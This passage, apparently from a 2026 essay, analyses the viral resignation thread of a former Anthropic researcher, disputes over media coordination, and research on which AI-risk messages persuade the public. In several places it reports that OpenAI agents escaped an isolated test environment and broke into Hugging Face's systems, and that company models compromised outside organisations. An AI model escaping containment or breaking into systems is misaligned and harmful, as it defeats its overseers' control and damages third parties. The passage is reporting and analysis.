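The number of views rose quickly and then levelled off. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million on 9 September. The count had passed 150 million by the following afternoon, and reached 169 million by 13 September and 173 million by 25 September. About two-thirds of the total came in roughly the first day. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so these figures include people who scrolled past and count repeat viewers more than once.

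Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, provided better evidence that the warning had reached a new audience. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), she described a group chat with other reporters, none of whom wrote about technology. One of them, an arts reporter in local news, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini said this had never happened to her before. The singer Sheryl Crow also urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

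Coxon began giving interviews on the day he posted. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the simplest hype critique, that the speaker is trying to get rich, but his warning could still have made the company sound powerful. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting". According to Gizmodo, he told *TIME* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" because the companies' chief executives had said similar things in public. By then he had a Wikipedia article, created the day after the thread.

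### A warning without a remedy

Forlini thought the warning was more likely to make people anxious than to change anything. Coxon had not named a project that somebody could shut down, proposed a law or said which executives should resign. He also offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger. Lorenz made the same complaint, calling the thread "vagueposting" and asking for proof of specific negligence.

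Coxon supplied three of the four elements in Robert Entman's account of framing: a problem (superintelligence that could kill everyone), a cause (two companies racing to build it) and a moral judgement (they were acting irresponsibly). The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had supplied less, since they blamed nobody. Coxon did not specify the fourth element, a remedy. His view that companies should not make the decision alone suggests some public control, but that could mean anything from a licence to a worldwide ban.

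The more serious gap is the lack of proof, which left readers to take Coxon's word for how the companies behaved. An employee who publishes internal emails risks being sued, which may explain why he did not. But Hubinger had confirmed what some researchers believed, and both companies had already reported that their agents had broken into real systems.

In *The contagion of fear*, Willison quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who objected that Coxon's predictions mentioned hacked infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would come about, and that Coxon was not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. Cantrill is right that three years of training language models do not qualify anyone to say whether a germ could kill everybody, but they do qualify Coxon to say how people at two AI companies talk about the danger and how far competition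 affects their decisions. His thread made both kinds of claim, and readers had good reason to trust him more about the companies.

### Amodei and the politicians

Because Coxon had not specified a remedy, people with very different plans could agree with him. By 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building more powerful models. In paddo's view, the two men had never disagreed about the facts, only about whether someone who accepts those facts should stay and keep building.

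Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act earlier that month. The bill would ban companies from developing superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and direct the American government to seek international agreements to the same end. On 10 September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack, which he called "reckless". His inquiry concerned that attack, not Coxon's allegations, so it cannot simply be attributed to Coxon's thread.

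*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling which suggested that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the whole of the previous year. The polling was by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of the AI industry, also described weeks of serious press coverage and many lawmakers calling for regulation. The polling concerns how much people were thinking about AI, not whether they agreed with Coxon about extinction, and it cannot separate the effect of his thread from that of everything else that happened that week.

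President Trump took the opposite side, writing that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Few voters probably had an opinion about effective altruism, the movement that had funded much of AI safety. The post introduced it to them by presenting worry about AI as un-American and as the concern of a particular group.

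### Why this resignation spread

Two days after the thread, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was repeating an old warning. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had already resigned over similar concerns on 9 February 2026, with a letter saying that the world was in peril. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, left in 2024 and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. By paddo's count, Coxon's post got 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies about six million views for Leike's.

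Leike and Sharma were also insiders. They were more senior than Coxon, and they worked on safety, so they knew more about the subject. Insiders are more credible than campaigners, but that alone cannot explain why people paid so much more attention to Coxon.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thought the circumstances had changed more than the message. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), he cited Nitasha Tiku's point in the *Washington Post* on 10 September that Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had guessed that a powerful enough model, put in a situation where it thought it could kill people, "just murders us". Claude did not exist then. By September 2026, Anthropic was worth $965 billion, was preparing to go public and had disclosed that its models had compromised at least three organisations. Newton, whose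 fiancé works at Anthropic, also mentioned that the public had generally turned against AI.

The Hugging Face attack was the most important of these changes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini called it a tangible example of AI doing something that would be considered a crime if a person had done it. Campaigners, who for a decade had needed analogies about aliens, anthills and aeroplanes to make the danger easy to picture, could now cite a real incident.

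The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a similar explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. The attack, along with breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, had since dried the ground out. He thought fear then spread because it is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from. In his view, Coxon had stumbled into this situation with no idea what would happen.

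These accounts explain why a warning that would have gone unnoticed in February could spread in September. They explain less well why the warning that spread was Coxon's. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the same danger, *An Alien Mind*. He was far more senior than Coxon, and the public mood was the same. Newton had written about OpenAI's warnings that Monday and admitted that Coxon's post did not make much of an impression on him at first.

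Coxon's wording probably helped his post get coverage. He named two companies and one danger in a post that takes ten seconds to read, and he had given up his job and his shares. Pachocki wrote in gentler terms and still worked for the company. Sharma's letter referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), and its readers spent some time guessing why he had left. Hubinger's reply to Coxon then gave reporters another, stranger story while most of them were still writing about the post.

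Chance must have played a large part too, though there is no way to test this. Posts that are already popular get shown to more people, so a small difference in the first hour can become a large one by the next morning. The July attack and the hostile public mood probably made it likely that some warning would spread widely that autumn. Coxon's was probably the one that did because of luck, Hubinger's reply and the thread's bluntness, which was the only one of the three that campaigners could copy.

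### Was it planned?

Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted his thread. Lambert guessed, based on what he considered normal practice, that Coxon had also told AI safety groups in private chats, perhaps that same morning, and asked them to share the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert conceded that all this looked like a well-executed campaign, but concluded that it was "an opportunistic media coordination" whose participants had no idea how far the story would go.

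On 15 September, Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that the press had told the wrong story about Coxon's resignation. Goertzel, who had once welcomed the publicity that the robot Sophia brought to AGI, accepted that Coxon was sincerely afraid and technically very able. In the popular version of the story, a programmer looks at what he is building, becomes frightened and quits. In Goertzel's version, someone who already feared AGI "invades Big Tech" and then chooses when to speak out, with help from a network that knows how to handle the media.

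Goertzel's evidence is a few facts about Coxon's background. In 2021, before working on advanced language models, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly received money from two funds connected with effective altruism. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, says Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public, but he is sure that the programme existed. Coxon also told *TIME* that he admired Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and hoped to do similar public communication.

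The careers charity 80,000 Hours has long advised people who want to do good to consider working at AI companies and improving them from inside. Goertzel infers that Coxon took the jobs for that reason and timed his resignation for maximum effect. He cites no statement from Coxon saying so, and no message from anyone who helped to plan it. Pretraining would also have been an odd choice for someone who wanted to make AI companies safer, since its purpose is to make models more capable. OpenAI had spent the previous weekend publishing its own warnings about self-improving AI, which is one innocent explanation for the timing.

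Even Coxon's lost shares don't help determine whether he acted on impulse or planned a campaign. He might have been too impulsive to wait two months for them, or he might have seen that giving them up would make him more believable.

Goertzel's better point is that Coxon had probably been worried about AI for years. If Coxon received a scholarship for people interested in the long-term future, that is decent evidence of it. But he does not seem to have hidden his views. In the opening post of his thread, he says how long he had worked at the two companies but not when he began to worry, and he described his plans to *TIME* within a week.

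### The report about a public relations firm

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews. It cited unnamed "familiar sources" and said that Coxon had previously insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the Pirate Wires announcement on the conservative forum Free Republic.

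A source whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, the firm knew the announcement was coming. Booking interviews for Coxon afterwards would be much weaker evidence of that, because anyone whose announcement drew 115 million views and many messages might accept an offer of help.

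The announcement includes Coxon's earlier denial but no response from him, DEY. or Soares to the new allegations. It also omits when he made the denial and when the firm started working for him. Those dates determine whether he told the truth. He did if, for example, he said on 9 September that nobody was helping him and hired DEY. on 12 September, but not if the firm was already arranging interviews when he said it.

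The next day, Johnston responded to the general charge of orchestration by making the same charge against the critics of AI safety advocates. He had used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that were attacking the advocates, and to sort the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the evaluation group METR. All nine had been around for a long time, but they became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation and a September essay by Amodei. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups such as Leading the Future.

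Johnston concluded that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". But he chose accounts that were already spreading these attacks, so his figures do not measure what share of all the criticism came from people with ties to the industry. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think talk of extinction is company hype. As with Goertzel's argument, links between people who agree do not prove that anyone coordinated them.

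The attackers also contradicted one another. Some said that safety advocates wanted to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, while others said they were pushing a left-wing or globalist agenda. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation, made shortly before, that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Effective altruism was still drawing attention two months later, when Digital Journal's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described a movement facing accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

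### What professional help would change

Even if DEY. confirmed every detail, the danger from superintelligence would be the same, because a publicist who books an interview doesn't affect how an AI system behaves. Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal documents to the press in 2021, had help from a public relations firm, and the documents were still genuine. AI companies also use publicists for their announcements, including the reassuring ones.

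But Haugen had documents, whereas much of what Coxon said about the companies' conduct rests on his own word. If he lied about who was helping him, people would have a reason to doubt the claims that nobody else can confirm, such as how far competition overrides caution in private. They would have no new reason to doubt what others have confirmed, since Hubinger's estimate and the companies' own incident reports do not depend on Coxon's honesty.

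Many people took Coxon's thread seriously because they assumed he had seen something at work that frightened him. If he already expected a catastrophe in 2021, his fear is weaker evidence about what was happening inside Anthropic than they supposed. Hubinger's fear also predates Claude. Lambert adds that people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, tend to work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Agreement among colleagues in such a place is not independent confirmation. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes the possibility of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks seriously.

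Disclosure of the publicist's help is a separate issue. Viewers of *SciShow* knew about ControlAI's sponsorship and could take it into account, but people who watched Coxon's interviews could not do the same for a publicist they had not heard of, particularly one who also represented many of the leading advocates for his cause. It would also matter who paid the firm, if anyone did, because funding from a donor with views on AI policy is different from Coxon spending his own savings on advice.

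Pirate Wires had a story because Coxon reportedly denied having such help. Telling his first interviewer that a firm used by AI safety groups was handling his calls would have done him very little harm, and most people would have forgotten it by the end of the interview.

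## Which messages change minds

Jacob Coxon told millions of people that AI might kill them. Ten months earlier, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) had advised campaigners to start by talking about jobs and children instead. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the marketing group that found that extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI. They also want to prevent a catastrophe, but they think this approach is more likely to succeed.

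### The case against opening with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues start from terror management theory, a psychological theory that people who are reminded they will die become defensive, cling to the views they already hold, and play down or avoid the message. They expect a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to catch people's attention and then make them defensive. They suspect that AI safety campaigners, who are unusual in having been moved to act by warnings of death, wrongly assume the same warnings will move everybody.

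They add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a fast scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. They also say that people respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, even though such deaths are rare.

The television film *The Day After* frightened Americans about nuclear war in 1983, which looks like a counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

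The theory is plausible, but its proponents acknowledge that they borrowed it from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Their Google search data do fit it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are only a rough guide to worry, though, because someone frightened of extinction has little reason to search for the phrase.

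An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

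Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from calling everything important, but it also guarantees that some theme comes last. The scores rank the messages without measuring how many people each would persuade, so the extinction messages might persuade nobody or almost as many people as the jobs messages. One bad message can also lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where one of the three messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored very poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the wording, but they tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what could be said.

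Their focus groups also revealed a problem with the winning theme, jobs. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of their own as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Awareness, worry, support and action

Message tests measure different stages of persuasion, such as whether people know that experts fear extinction from AI, are troubled by it, want a law, or do anything to get one. People can reach one stage without reaching the next, so two messages can both test well but have very different effects.

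Awareness is the easiest to raise. In April 2023, 350 Americans in seven groups of 50 each read or watched one news item about extinction risk for the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*. Before and after, they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. By this measure, awareness of AI rose in 52 per cent of those who read an *Economist* article and in about 30 per cent of those who saw items from Fox News. Participants also trusted Fox less, which fits James Druckman's finding that people accept frames from sources they consider credible.

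The same items raised average concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item, which is some evidence that blunt messages are effective.

But the Observatory had no control group. People who are asked the same question again just after reading that AI could kill everyone can easily guess which answer the researchers want. The groups were also small. Awareness rose in 48 per cent of the people who read Yudkowsky's essay, which differs from the figure for *The Economist* by two people. A pilot by Noah Wilson has a similar weakness. After about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned, but people tend to agree when a researcher asks whether the material affected them.

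Many people also support the policies without much persuasion. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of people agreed with the one-sentence statement, and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other priorities were more important. They often mentioned climate change, which the Center for AI Safety had left out of the statement.

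Pollsters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, because describing only a policy's benefits can inflate support. Support for oversight held up under several wordings. Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, which helps moderates more than MIRI. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but it asked about policies more fairly than most advocacy groups do.

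Fewer researchers have measured whether messages lead people to act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, applied for funding on Manifund with *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, which described a "mobilization gap" between concern and participation. The group then ran a randomised trial, published in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

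The index seems to be relative, so a score of 100 means that a harm did best, not that everyone was ready to act. The most consistent result in this research is that extinction came last in both this trial and Seismic's test, which used different methods in different countries. The top themes differed, but Seismic's American test included no messages about the environment, the theme that came first in Britain.

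### A jobs message that changed opinions but not behaviour

A large experiment on jobs shows how much these outcomes can differ. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. One group read a statement by a fictional politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Other groups read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read none. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they had taken it in.

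The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and why, and offered them three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. The table shows the change from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
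| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people think about job losses and want political action, but it did not make them more willing to sign. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention and reduced willingness to sign. The researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views.

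Participants' stated willingness to act was also a poor guide to what they did. About 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent of the sample did so when they got a link at the end of the survey. This casts doubt on Seismic's advice to talk about jobs, which Trippenbach and colleagues based on what people said would make them act. A jobs campaign might still work, since participants read only one speech by a fictional politician, whereas a union can repeat its message for months and organise a meeting afterwards. But Battiston and colleagues show that a familiar worry is not enough to get people to act.

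### What repeated polls show

Polls that ask the same question year after year can track the effect of real coverage, but they cannot separate the causes of a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has one of the longest series. In 2021, 37 per cent of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. It has hardly moved since, and was 52 per cent in June 2026.

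Awareness of extinction risk has risen more steadily. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked people an open question about the most likely causes of extinction. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share who mentioned AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough, because some people do not take the questions seriously, and gives more weight to the trend than to the latest figure. "Robots" also counts as an answer, so some of the 24 per cent may have had fictional robots in mind, such as those in *The Terminator*. In Britain, researchers who asked a similar question estimated that 9 per cent of adults would mention AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change.

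Other worries grew in 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also increased over the year.

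YouGov polling found that between March 2025 and later that year, the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell. This suggests that people's concern about AI does not depend only on the threat to their own jobs.

### Worried people with other priorities

Even people who expect AI to cause human extinction may not base their vote on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues.

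About 2 per cent of voters both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI as a top issue, while a quarter thought it likely but did not. So about 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 6 per cent of all voters. Rounding makes the exact figure uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to how people rank AI.

Many people who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may not really believe it. Or they may believe it but see nothing they could do about it, or no candidate who would act. A campaign might persuade the first group with more evidence of danger, but it would need to offer the second a remedy and a candidate to vote for.

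AI's importance to voters rose sharply in the week of Coxon's resignation, but from a low level. Shortly before the midterm elections that November, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported another survey that ranked living costs well ahead of AI.

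The increases are hard to attribute to campaigners. The largest jump in Pew's series came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. That period included the pause letter and the extinction statement, but also ChatGPT's first months of public use. Campaigners then spent far more on videos and advertisements, while Pew's figure stayed flat. The spending may still have had an effect, because Pew asks about AI in daily life rather than extinction, and the figure might have fallen without the campaigns. Many of the other increases have obvious causes outside campaigners' control, such as layoffs, electricity bills and nearby data centres.

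Campaigners could learn more by advertising in randomly chosen places and then comparing opinion there with opinion elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute first ran its Protect What's Human advertisements in only five states, which would have been a good opportunity for such a test.

### Starting with jobs, children or data centres

Evidence that people care more about nearer harms has led some safety advocates to propose a coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men, with signs that few passers-by would have understood. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that rich technology workers talking about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that issues such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will.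 McCoy traces these issues to the enormous power of a few investors and executives who answer to nobody, which also worries safety advocates.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is telling ChatGPT. A campaigner could start a conversation with any of them without mentioning superintelligence.

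A technology founder made the same case on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 with figures on opposition to data centres. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them, and a petition with about 1,800 signatures had stopped one in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, had drawn about 300 people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PauseAI, since a town council can refuse one building much more easily than a government can stop a global industry. But the chance of winning is part of why people attend meetings. A reader who thought extinction risk was massively overblown replied that they would never join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about the harms they could already see.

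Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, opposes building a mass movement. He worries that a coalition addressing everybody's concerns will drop extinction, the one concern that brought safety advocates into it. He also argues that popular demands are not necessarily good policy, and that AI safety could lose its reputation for expertise if the movement is badly run.

People who join because of another harm may also be satisfied too early. A town that blocks a data centre has protected its water supply, but the company can build in the next county and train the same model there. In an older debate on the forum about how to promote concern for the distant future, a philosopher gave the example of telling people to eat less meat for their health. Some will switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.

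Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this could happen. They want campaigners to use public anger about chatbots to win rules that also apply to larger dangers. Such rules include safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. They compare this strategy to the environmental movement, which combined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one lasting political cause, but they call the comparison a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

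Whether the plan works depends on the details of the law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. Even a compulsory test before release could come too late if a company's own staff are already using the model. A coalition can produce useful rules for extinction risk if its lawyers make sure the rules also cover what happens inside laboratories. Parents and unions have little reason to insist on that, so somebody in the coalition has to keep talking about extinction.

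This does not require hiding the other harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no reliable sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about those harms. Safety advocates can be open about their main concern while supporting a union's campaign on its own merits. If they conceal that concern, journalists are likely to find out, and their allies may feel used.

### What the events of 2026 put in doubt

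Research from 2025 may already be out of date because most of it measured reactions to a danger nobody had seen. Two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August 2026, suggest how quickly that could change. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to messages about AI.

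In the first round, the researchers used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

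The researchers give no figures for the change, and they altered more than one thing between rounds. In the second script, they also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Such comparisons, which safety researchers used to dislike, may have helped participants understand the danger.

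Engagious recommends covering both near and distant harms, starting with jobs, children and data centres, then describing the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes, and finishing with specific rules. It found that participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps the coalition's case for safety tests and a "kill switch", although nobody in these groups had to choose between a worldwide halt and cheaper AI.

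By the time Coxon resigned in September, the claim that extinction was too abstract to interest the public looked much weaker. This follows from the Seismic argument. If *The Day After* worked because people had seen Hiroshima, a real attack by AI agents should make warnings about AI easier to believe, though the attack killed nobody and is a long way from extinction. The response to Coxon's thread also suggests that such warnings can attract wide attention.

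The claim about death is harder to judge. Trippenbach and colleagues expected a frightening message to attract attention at first and then meet resistance, so high views in a single week fit their theory. Evidence against it would have to come from people who were still worried months later or had acted on their worry.

The wide agreement between the parties may also be less secure than it looked. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute described partisan differences as negligible. In YouGov's late-September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not prove that opinion split over the summer. But President Trump had just called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and a message that worked on both parties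 in August might not work on both now.

The finding that voters give AI low priority has held up better, since the midterm polls taken after the resignation still put living costs far ahead. The test of the six themes dates from October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so it is unknown whether extinction would still finish last. Seismic could find out by showing the same 18 messages to another thousand Americans.
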